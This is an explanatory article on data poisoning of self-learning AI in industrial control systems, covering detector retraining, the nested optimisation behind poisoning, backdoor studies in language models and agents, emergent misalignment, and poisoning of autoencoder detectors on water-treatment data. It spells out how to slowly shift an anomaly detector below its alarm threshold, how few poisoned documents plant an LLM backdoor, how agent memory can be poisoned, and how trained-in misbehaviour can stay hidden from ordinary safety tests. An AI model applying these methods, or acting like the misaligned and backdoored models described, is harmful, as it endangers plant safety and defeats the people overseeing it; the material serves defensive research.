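# Data poisoning of self-learning AI systems and the damage from industrial intrusions

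## Learning systems in industrial plants and the ways they can be attacked

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data an AI system learns from, so that it learns something the attacker wants. Factories, power stations and waterworks use AI systems to watch for attacks, predict breakdowns and advise operators. Some of these systems keep learning from the plant's records after installation. An intruder who alters those records can change how such a system behaves later, in some cases even after losing access to the plant.

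This hypothetical case follows a scenario that Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai tested on recorded water-treatment data in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021). An intruder takes control of the sensor that measures the water level in a tank. The plant has an anomaly detector, a model that learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. Every week the plant's software retrains the detector on the latest readings, leaving out any that set off an alarm. The intruder first falsifies the level too slightly to set off an alarm, so the false readings enter the next training set and the retrained detector tolerates a somewhat larger error. The intruder then increases the error a little after each retraining. Some weeks later, the sensor reports that the tank is nearly empty when it is full. The controller therefore keeps the inlet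 open, and the tank overflows. The detector would have flagged such a reading in the first week, but after retraining on the false readings it raises no alarm.

### Parts of an industrial control system

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the sensors, controllers, operator screens and servers that together run an industrial process. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the control loop as the basic unit. A sensor turns a physical property such as level or temperature into an electrical signal. A controller compares the measurement with a set point, the value at which engineers want to hold the process, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor,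 carries out the command, and the sensor measures the result. Each cycle takes between milliseconds and minutes. Engineers also nest loops, so that a measurement in one loop determines the set point of another. A false reading can then misdirect equipment far from the sensor that produced it.

The controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a specialised real-time computer wired to the sensors and actuators. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software collects readings from the PLCs and sends them commands. Operators monitor the process and adjust set points on a screen called the human-machine interface. A server called the historian stores past sensor readings and machine states. Some processes also have a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when the process crosses a fixed limit. In the illustration, a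 high-level cut-off with its own sensor would have closed the inlet regardless of what the detector had learned.

Kravchik and colleagues place the attack detector on the same part of the network as the SCADA computer and the historian, while the sensors and PLCs are on a remote part that may cover a large area. The detector therefore relies on the numbers that the PLC passes on and has no independent measurement of the tank. In their scenario, a falsified sensor reading reaches both the PLC and the detector.

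### AI at each level of the plant

Engineers commonly sort plant equipment by the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI at every level.

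| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
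| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Maintenance predictions from historian data; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT systems | AI agents and language models for business processes; threat detection on combined plant and IT data |

The examples include both established and potential uses, and CISA gives no figures for how many plants have either. Predictive models are typical of levels 0 to 3. Large language models (LLMs), which work with text, are typical of levels 4 and 5, where they may run on data exported from the plant. The historian at level 3 is especially important because models on several other levels can draw their training data from it.

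Vendors are also building AI into OT devices, some of which may need an internet connection to function. Plants may also use AI agents, which are software that uses a model to plan and take actions on its own. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, says that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and advises organisations to restrict agents to low-risk tasks.

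### Four ways a system takes in new behaviour

With one-off training, developers fit a model to a dataset, test it and install it. Its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, then stay fixed. The small pre-trained models on PLCs are trained this way. The data such a model processes after installation cannot change it, so an attacker has to reach the training data or the model beforehand.

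A self-learning system, by contrast, keeps changing its behaviour in response to data gathered during operation. The most familiar arrangement is periodic retraining. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) reports that many plants do this offline. Engineers build or refresh a model from selected historian logs and exported files, then put the new version into service. Software retrains the detector in the opening illustration more often, automatically using newly collected readings. Kravchik and colleagues call this online training, although the updates still come at intervals. Offline retraining gives engineers a chance to inspect the data, but it also means that the data pass through more files and more people handle them before they reach the model.

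A system that learns continuously adjusts almost as fast as readings arrive. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. They did not change the detectors' underlying models, but every hour they recalculated the statistical reference that defines a normal prediction error, using a 12-hour window of data that ended an hour earlier. Under such a scheme, a disturbance lasting 13 hours could fill the whole window and define what counts as normal, unless a rule suspended the updates.

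Agent memory consists of text or records that an agent saves and reads again in later tasks, without changing the model's parameters. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces an entry from when the agent writes it, through storage and retrieval, to when it influences a decision. The entry may then spread to other agents, and someone may eventually delete it or restore an earlier version of the memory. A large context window, the amount of text a model can process at one time, is not memory in this sense because its contents do not automatically carry over into later sessions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a paper on attacks against agent memory, reports that current agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction.

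### Concept drift

Plants accept the risks of retraining because an old model stops fitting the process. The usual cause is concept drift, a genuine change in the process over time. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines it as a change in either the statistical properties of the incoming data or the relationship between the inputs and the quantity the model predicts. Drift can be abrupt, as when engineers change a production recipe; gradual, as when a pump wears; or recurring, as with the seasons. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) points out that a detector may raise persistent false alarms if it is not adapted to the new conditions. Its remedy is to suspend anomaly decisions when the operating regime changes, retrain on data representative of the new normal, and then resume, which depends on choosing those data correctly.

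Shi and colleagues measured how large the shift can be. Using recordings from a water-treatment testbed, they set a threshold that only 1% of normal training readings exceeded. In the later test recording, between 78% and 80% of normal readings exceeded it for four of the five detectors, and 1.3% did for the fifth. The physical cause is unknown. All five detectors processed the same plant's data, so the size of the problem evidently depends on the detector as well as the plant.

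Updating did not always help. Shi and colleagues compared fifteen combinations of detector and dataset by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack reading scores as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one (0.5 is guesswork). In eight combinations, a screening test had indicated that the old reference still fitted, and updating it lowered the AUC every time. The AUC of the detector that had barely drifted on the water-treatment data fell from 0.887 to about 0.52. In the other seven, the test supported an update, and four improved. Updating can also make a long attack part of the reference. A plant that retrains on a fixed schedule, without checking whether the model needs it, takes that risk for an uncertain gain in accuracy. CISA and its partners nevertheless advise operators to keep refining models with new plant data, and in the same passage they name data poisoning as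 a threat to plan for.

Retraining safely is harder because drift often looks like an attack. During a transition the readings mix old and new patterns, and *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes how this makes evolving normal behaviour hard to distinguish from a true anomaly. Anomaly detection methods commonly assume that the process is stable, while drift detection methods commonly assume that anomalies are rare. A patient intruder can violate both assumptions at once. Even a confirmed anomaly may not be an attack. *Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments* (2026) lists interference, device malfunction and transmission errors as causes, as well as malicious attacks.

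### How poisoning differs from other attacks

According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet issued by the US National Security Agency with other US and allied agencies, treats weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks. A taxonomy from NIST (2025) distinguishes poisoning, which happens while a model is learning, from evasion, which happens after it is put into use.

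In a data poisoning attack, an intruder inserts or modifies training samples. After the intruder stops, the model keeps what it learned, and the poisoned samples remain in the archive, where the next retraining may use them again. Ozbek and colleagues point out that attack recordings can also enter a "normal" dataset by accident, through missing labels or careless merging of files, and the resulting model is the same as if an intruder had put them there.

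False readings can mislead a running controller even if it does not learn from data. The control program is intact, but it computes a command for a situation that does not exist. An ordinary controller resumes correct commands within a cycle or so once true readings return. The physical consequences remain, such as a flooded floor or a pump that ran dry, and so do the false numbers in the historian. If nobody marks that period as false, engineers may later train a detector on it, so that the attack on the controller unintentionally poisons the detector as well. Engineers can also design the controller itself from collected data, a practice that *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) examines. Corrupting the design data can build a fault into the controller, which may then respond badly even to true readings.

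Evasion means crafting an input that a fixed model misjudges, often by changing a legitimate input too slightly for a person to notice. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work indicating that an intruder who controls only some of a plant's sensors may find it very hard to cause serious physical effects while also evading a neural-network detector. This difficulty is a reason to try poisoning. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden response during training and later supplies the input that triggers it.

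Agents face a similar short-lived attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will process. The Australian Signals Directorate lists it separately from data poisoning and from inputs crafted to cause misclassification. The injection ends with the session unless the agent saves the text to memory, in which case the instruction can come back in later sessions.

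Even without an attacker, a model becomes outdated and keeps losing accuracy as the industrial process changes. The standard remedy for this ordinary drift is to retrain the model on fresh data. But if an intruder is still altering the data, retraining builds those alterations into the model.

### Where an intruder can alter the data

A sensor reading passes through several places before a model learns from it, and tampering at each has different side effects. An intruder can replace the sensor, reprogram it or influence it from outside. The controller then also acts on the false value, so the intruder has to poison the detector without disturbing the process enough for an operator to notice. Spare sensors guard against faults but offer less protection against intruders. Kravchik and colleagues observe that neighbouring sensors usually share a location, a level of protection and a supplier,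 so an intruder who can reach one can probably reach the rest.

Field sites may report to a control centre over telephone lines, cable, radio or satellite, and plants must often support old protocols that lack modern security features. An intruder on the link between the PLC and the control centre could send false values to the detector and the historian while the controller still receives true ones. Kravchik and colleagues consider such access less realistic than a compromised sensor because operators can physically protect the PLC and its connection.

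Tampering inside the historian changes stored values but not the number of records, and the process keeps running normally, so operators see no physical symptom. An intruder can also prepare by using the historian's records to learn how the plant normally runs. CISA and its partners warn that an attacker can use centralised operating data to aim for a more targeted effect on the plant.

Data from the historian is usually exported and labelled before it reaches the model. Engineers combine historian files with alarm logs, operators' notes and data from engineering workstations, and software then cleans and aligns the result. Errors at this stage do most harm to detectors that learn from normal data alone, because they have no examples of attacks to compare with, and anything included in the normal data counts as normal.

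A supplier's model may arrive already corrupted, even if the plant's own data is flawless. NIST uses the term "model poisoning" for direct tampering with a model's parameters, including cases where a supplier of model technology adds malicious code. An operator who buys a device with built-in AI may not know what data the vendor trained it on or where the model runs, so the agencies advise buyers to demand these details by contract.

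An agent can be attacked through anything it reads. Text from emails and documents can enter its long-term memory, and in a plant the source might be a maintenance ticket or a supplier's bulletin. The attacker needs no access to the memory store. Lin and colleagues describe attacks that work through ordinary queries to the agent, and others in which the attacker only alters a web page that the agent visits during its normal work. The agent summarises the page, saves the summary and may retrieve it weeks later for a different task. Summarising can also add errors to memory when nobody intends harm, because the agent may record a tentative remark as an established fact.

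## How corrupted data changes what a model learns

An attacker who poisons training data can influence the model only through the defender's training procedure, so the attacker has to predict how that procedure will respond to the altered data. Researchers write this as two optimisation problems, one nested inside the other.

### Two nested optimisations

The defender solves the inner problem, which is ordinary training. In a lightly simplified version of the notation in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, it reads:

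$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p^{\delta},\, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $D$ for the clean training samples. The attacker controls the samples $D_p$ and makes the changes $\delta$ to them, which produces $D_p^{\delta}$. The sign $\cup$ means that the clean and altered samples are pooled. The training loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ fits the pooled data, and "arg min" means the parameters that make this loss smallest. The trained model has those parameters, $\theta^{*}$.

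The attacker solves the outer problem:

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; A(\theta^{*})$$

$\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, for example only those too small to set off an alarm. $A$ measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. The changes $\delta$ affect $A$ only through $\theta^{*}$, so in principle the attacker has to retrain the model for each candidate change to find out its effect.

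The attacker's goal determines $A$. Let $V$ be a set of clean samples kept out of training, and let $L(V, \theta^{*})$ be the trained model's error on them. Let $V_t$ be the inputs the attacker targets, labelled with the answers the attacker wants, and let $V_t^{+}$ be such inputs with a trigger added.

| Attack | The attacker minimises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | $-L(V, \theta^{*})$ | The model makes more errors on ordinary inputs |
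| Targeted error | $L(V, \theta^{*}) + L(V_t, \theta^{*})$ | The model misjudges the chosen inputs and handles the rest normally |
| Backdoor | $L(V, \theta^{*}) + L(V_t^{+}, \theta^{*})$ | The model misjudges inputs that contain the trigger and handles the rest normally |

General degradation is the easiest of these to notice, because any accuracy test on clean data reveals it. The attacks in the other two rows include the term $L(V, \theta^{*})$, which keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs, so the same test doesn't detect them. A backdoor's trigger can occur naturally in the model's input, in which case the attacker doesn't have to supply it.

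The overflowing tank in the opening illustration is a targeted error. Kravchik and colleagues take $A$ to be the detector's prediction error on a recording of the planned attack, because a large error sets off the alarm. Normal readings must stay below the alarm threshold as well as the false ones, because a burst of false alarms would give the intruder away. They assume the intruder knows the detector's parameters and retraining schedule.

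Solving the nested problem exactly is rarely practical. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, the standard gradient method takes time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so a model twice as large takes eight times as long. This makes the method too slow for modern networks with millions of parameters. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes back-gradient descent, which approximates the answer without fully solving the inner problem. Many backdoor experiments skip the optimisation and add examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* also points out that several methods for degrading deep networks assume the attacker controls almost the whole training set, so their success is not very surprising.

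### A detector that follows a running average

The nested problem can be solved by hand for a very simple detector. Suppose that it stores one number, the learned mean $m$, which starts at 50. It raises an alarm when a reading is more than 10 away from $m$. After each accepted reading $x$, it moves the mean by 5% of the gap:

$$m \leftarrow m + 0.05\,(x - m)$$

An intruder who wants the detector to accept a reading of 80 must first raise the mean by 20, to 70. The fastest way is to always send the highest false reading that raises no alarm, say 9.9 above the current mean. Each such reading raises the mean by 0.05 × 9.9 = 0.495, so after 41 updates the mean is about 70.3. A reading of 80 is now only 9.7 above the mean, and the detector accepts it. The last false reading was itself about 79.7, and none of the 41 raised an alarm.

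Now suppose that only a fifth of the readings are false, scattered at random, and the rest stay at 50. A false reading still pushes the mean up by 0.495, but every true one pulls it back by 5% of the distance $d$ it has already moved. The two effects balance when

$$0.2 \times 0.495 = 0.8 \times 0.05 \times d$$

which gives $d \approx 2.5$. The mean hovers around 52.5, give or take about 1 because of chance runs of false readings, and the intruder can go on for years without getting a reading of 80 accepted.

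Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved the general version of both results. Their detector stores the centroid, which is the mean of many measurements at once, and raises an alarm when a new point lies further from it than a fixed radius. They express the shift $D$ in radii. If the detector averages over a window of fixed size $n$ and the attacker supplies every point, then after $i$ points

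$$D = \frac{i}{n}$$

A 5% step corresponds to $n = 20$, so moving two radii takes 40 points placed exactly on the boundary, or 41 at the slightly cautious 9.9. If the attacker supplies only a fraction $\nu$ of the points, the expected shift can never exceed

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

For $\nu = 0.2$ this is a quarter of a radius, the 2.5 of the example.

A detector is much harder to shift if it averages over all the data it has received. Starting with $n$ points, it shifts by at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ radii after $i$ false points, so the number of false points needed grows exponentially with the distance. With 20 initial points, a shift of two radii takes at least 128 false readings instead of 40, and a shift of five radii takes almost 3,000 instead of 100. But each new reading counts for less than the last, so the detector also stops following genuine drift.

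The cap for partial control depends on the detector continuing to accept genuine readings. In the example, it stops accepting them once the mean passes 60, because true readings of 50 are then more than 10 away. They set off alarms and are left out of the updates, so nothing pulls the mean back. An intruder who supplies just over half of the readings can push the mean that far, but doing so causes many false alarms. Kloft and Laskov use these alarms to trigger a defence. In their protected version, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and suspends learning when the false alarm rate exceeds a set limit. With that limit at 0.5% and a fifth of the data false, the cap rises only from 0.25 to about 0.26 radii.

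Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 classes of known exploits. An attacker with full control never had to replace more than 35% of the original number of training points. With partial control, the attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. These shares are small because the exploits lay at most 0.18 radii outside the boundary, whereas the false reading of 80 has to cover two radii. For one exploit, the theory predicted a minimum share of 15.2%. In simulation, that attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

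The reassuring part of this analysis applies poorly to an industrial plant. An attacker who wants to supply a fifth of a busy website's traffic has to compete with thousands of visitors, but whoever controls a level sensor supplies all of its readings. For that signal $\nu$ is therefore 1, unless the training set also contains plenty of older, clean data. Even when only a fifth of the readings are false, it matters whether they are spread over a month or sent in one block, because 41 false readings in a row reach 70 however many true ones came before. Neural detectors that combine dozens of signals are harder to analyse than an average, and tests on them have given more mixed results.

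### How much altered data an attack needs

In the running average, the share of false data decides the outcome because true and false readings describe the same quantity and pull against each other. Some attacks on language models behave similarly. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with varying shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they predicted clean text than matched clean models. The relative loss of quality, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

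$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ are fitted constants. (This $\Delta$ has nothing to do with the set of permitted changes above.) Halder and colleagues prove that $a$ should normally be 2 if the model responds smoothly to the poison. The parameters then move in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and near the bottom of a smooth valley the error grows with the square of the distance moved, so half the poison would do a quarter of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and drifted with model size and training time. They suggest that rare examples with outsized influence are responsible, and offer this as a hypothesis.

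The share of training text that is poisoned also affects how much a model's preferences change. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports on attempts to make models favour one entity over another by planting text in public discussions. A small model trained without poisoned text chose the entity promoted by the attack 55.3% of the time. This rose to 58.3% when 0.001% of the training text was poisoned, to 64.8% at 0.01% and to 73.9% at 0.1%.

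Backdoors follow a different rule. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest test of this, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, the usual ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions and ran every combination three times.

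The planted behaviour was deliberately simple and easy to measure. The model should write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack counted as a success if it raised perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, by more than 50. It failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

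Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. They continued training a half-trained model so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had processed. They also fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a small specialised dataset) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

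A likely reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it does not correct the model's response to the trigger the way true readings correct the running average.

The figure of 250 was measured for the gibberish behaviour and may not apply to others. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviour needs more data, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *SilentCall* (2026), on hidden actions in AI agents, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on one model with 4 billion parameters. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples mattered here too, but the number needed was several times higher than 250.

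In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the initial training text, trained the models further on clean data until they worked as agents, and then checked whether a trigger made the agents carry out an attacker's command. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, carried out the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% with another. With the weaker trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly's number, the figure was 1.4% in a single run. Success rose with model size throughout, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest with the stronger trigger. Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, the experiment does not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text matters for such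 behaviour.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data created a backdoor rather than diluting one.

In the main experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a language model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. These poisoned lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that such output can still pass traits to a second copy of the same model, an effect known as subliminal learning. A copy trained on the 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these added, the copy used German to answer 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and none that did not. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone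 did not have this effect, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists led to German answers at most 4% of the time.

Their explanation is that the name Michael and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training can attach the trait to either. Attaching it to the task requires a smaller change to the model, because the task takes up most of each example and the name is one word. The trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which rules out the task and leaves the name as the cause.

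A small regression model puts this into a formula. The fraction $L$ of the trait that appears on questions containing the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poison to 1 for data of exactly the same kind. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger respectively, and $a$ is much the smaller. (These symbols, too, are separate from those used earlier.) With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while any amount of unrelated data leaves it at 0.03. The measured rates were 0% and 72%, but Clarke and colleagues picked the constants to illustrate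 the shape of the curve, so the closeness is no independent confirmation.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, which is closer to the models used in a plant than a chatbot is. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier learned to label patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 whether or not it had clean data. It classified only 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, since the poisoned data did not include those digits. This rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of the digits 0 to 4. In this case, the clean data spread an existing backdoor to new inputs. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the rate to 6.2%.

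The clean data has to resemble the poison but lack the trigger. General instruction data had no effect in the German experiment, which required about 500 poisoned examples however much clean data was available. One of the two language models also learned the trait without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned lists. Apart from the classifier result, this evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models on poison the researchers built themselves, and they did not test sensor data. Still, a plant that mixes a contractor's files with its own records is combining data of the same kind, and a trial training run on the contractor's files alone could look harmless even if the combined dataset is not.

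### Emergent misalignment

Language models sometimes learn much more than what the attacker put into the data. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to bad behaviour on subjects the examples didn't cover.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 with a model fine-tuned to write insecure code. According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of the model's sampled answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the effect depended on what the code implied about its author's intentions.

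Other narrow datasets have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial data. Harmless examples can also have a broad effect. Clarke and colleagues used a dataset of bird names that had gone out of use since the 19th century. When the dataset also included modern names for contrast, one model answered 71.9% of general questions in a 19th-century manner when the trigger name was present, though the researchers found their automated judge lenient.

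Researchers disagree about why such narrow lessons spread. One explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of author. The harmful examples act as evidence of a bad author and shift the model towards that representation, which it then uses for every subject. Another explanation is that some of the parameter changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a test on a model with 14 billion parameters. Removing a set of persona-related directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0. Adding those directions to a model that had received no harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing them from the parameter updates instead made almost no difference. These results fit the first explanation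 better, but they come from one model, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the question as open.

How often the effect occurs is also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points to evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers, and that a single rate does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies a lot between questions. They could partly predict this variation from the model's internal activity before the harmful training. When they changed the learning schedule, they found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

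All of these results concern language models. A detector that outputs only an anomaly score has no broader behaviour to corrupt, so in a plant the risk lies with assistants and agents fine-tuned on maintenance advice or operating records. Users would quickly notice broad misbehaviour, which is a drawback for an intruder who wants to stay hidden, but the misbehaviour can become conditional. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on simple tasks, each with an instruction that asked for the cheating. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to confine the bad behaviour to prompts that contain the instruction. After training on the cheating examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that instruction were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% under that instruction but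 was 4.5% under an ordinary one. A safety test that used only ordinary instructions would have missed the problem.

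## Attack detectors that learn to treat an attack as normal

A running average tracks one signal, but the signals in a plant change together. When a valve opens, the flow rises and the tank it feeds starts to fill. Many researchers therefore build attack detectors from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses recent readings and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs unfamiliar combinations of readings less accurately than familiar ones, so the detector treats a large error as a sign of an attack.

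### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

The detector that Kravchik and colleagues poisoned in 2021 takes in blocks of recent readings, with each signal scaled so that its normal values run from −0.5 to 0.5. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example block of 20 time steps of four signals, or 80 numbers. A narrow layer in the network reduces these to 53 values, and later layers expand them back to 80. The narrow layer has too little room for a plain copy, so the network has to rely on regularities such as the link between inflow and level. It learns these during training, which adjusts its parameters to minimize the squared difference between readings and reconstructions.

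In operation, the detector finds the worst-reconstructed signal at each moment. If $x_{k,j}$ is the reading of signal $j$ at time $k$ and $\hat{x}_{k,j}$ is its reconstruction, the error at that time is

$$r_k = \max_j \left| \hat{x}_{k,j} - x_{k,j} \right|$$

The detector raises an alarm if this error stays above a threshold $\tau$ throughout a short window of time, which means that even the smallest error in the window exceeds it:

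$$\min_k r_k > \tau$$

Without the window, every brief spike in a noisy sensor would cause a false alarm. The usual threshold in these experiments was 0.2, a fifth of a signal's normal range.

Suppose a tank has been filling for an hour and its level sensor suddenly shows a nearly empty tank. A low level can be normal, but this one does not fit the recent inflow. The network reconstructs a higher level, the error stays large, and the alarm goes off.

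### Retraining on readings that raised no alarm

In the experiments, the software retrained the network to keep up with drift. Each round started from the current network and used new readings and the most recent part of the old training data. The software left out any readings that had raised an alarm.

This exclusion stops an intruder from feeding the planned attack straight into the training data. Each false reading has to stay within the threshold, so a large change takes many rounds.

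The detector is vulnerable because it selects its own training data. If a false level reading is 0.15 above the network's reconstruction and the alarm threshold is 0.2, the detector raises no alarm and adds the reading to its training set. Retraining might then move the reconstruction up by 0.10, which reduces the error on such readings to 0.05. The next false reading can be 0.25 above the original reconstruction, which would have raised an alarm before retraining. The running average failed in the same way.

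An autoencoder is harder to poison than an average because the false readings have to be consistent with the readings around them. The blocks of readings overlap, so each false value appears in many of them, alongside different earlier and later values. According to Kravchik and colleagues, the intruder has to supply a plausible signal for at least one full cycle of the process, even if the planned attack is much shorter. The intruder must also keep the retrained detector from raising alarms on true readings. In the experiments, poisoning sometimes caused normal data to set off alarms, and the attack algorithm then added clean readings until the alarms stopped.

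*Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes the same attack on greenhouse controls, where an autoencoder retrains on a moving window of data because conditions change with plant growth and the seasons. Slow, false changes in humidity could be mistaken for the effects of plant growth or the seasons.

### From network traffic to water tanks

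Gradual poisoning of anomaly detectors was first a concern in computer networks. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied detectors for large backbone networks that used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the few directions in which the data vary most, and the detector counts variation in any other direction as abnormal. An attacker can add irregular extra traffic along the route of a planned attack until PCA includes that direction among the normal ones. In experiments, extra traffic averaging 10% on the affected links raised the share of missed attacks from 4% to 24%. In a slower version, the attacker increased the extra traffic by 5% from week to week, and after three weeks the planned attack had a 50% chance of going undetected.

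The first test on industrial autoencoders, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), suggested that they were much harder to poison. It used recordings from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that purifies water in six stages, each with its own PLC. The public dataset contains 51 sensor readings and actuator states, recorded every second over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks.

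Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten attacks that falsified a sensor and tried to make the detector accept them through poisoning. None succeeded at full strength. In most of them, the false value was far outside the training data. In one, a level sensor reported 1.814 on a scale where the highest training value was 1. When the researchers made the false values less extreme, four of the ten attacks succeeded. One of the four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold, and halving the threshold to 0.1 stopped it. Adding two related signals to the model stopped the other three. The researchers concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated".

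A year later, Kravchik and colleagues reported that poisoning could hide all seven of the SWaT attacks they selected, which were among the ten in the earlier study. The main change was in the attack data. The attack recordings contain only the falsified values, and the researchers could not reliably work out what the sensors would have shown otherwise, so they simulated the attacks by making the same kinds of changes to normal recordings. The simulated attacks moved a reading by no more than the width of its normal range. They also left out three attacks on pressure and flow sensors, two of which had been by far the most extreme in the earlier study, and trained the network to a lower error before poisoning it.

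They did not vary these conditions one at a time, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain. The most likely explanation is that the false values were less extreme. In tests on artificial wave signals, the better of the two poisoning methods could usually hide a change of 0.9 if the false value stayed inside the signal's normal range, but only about 0.4 if it went outside it.

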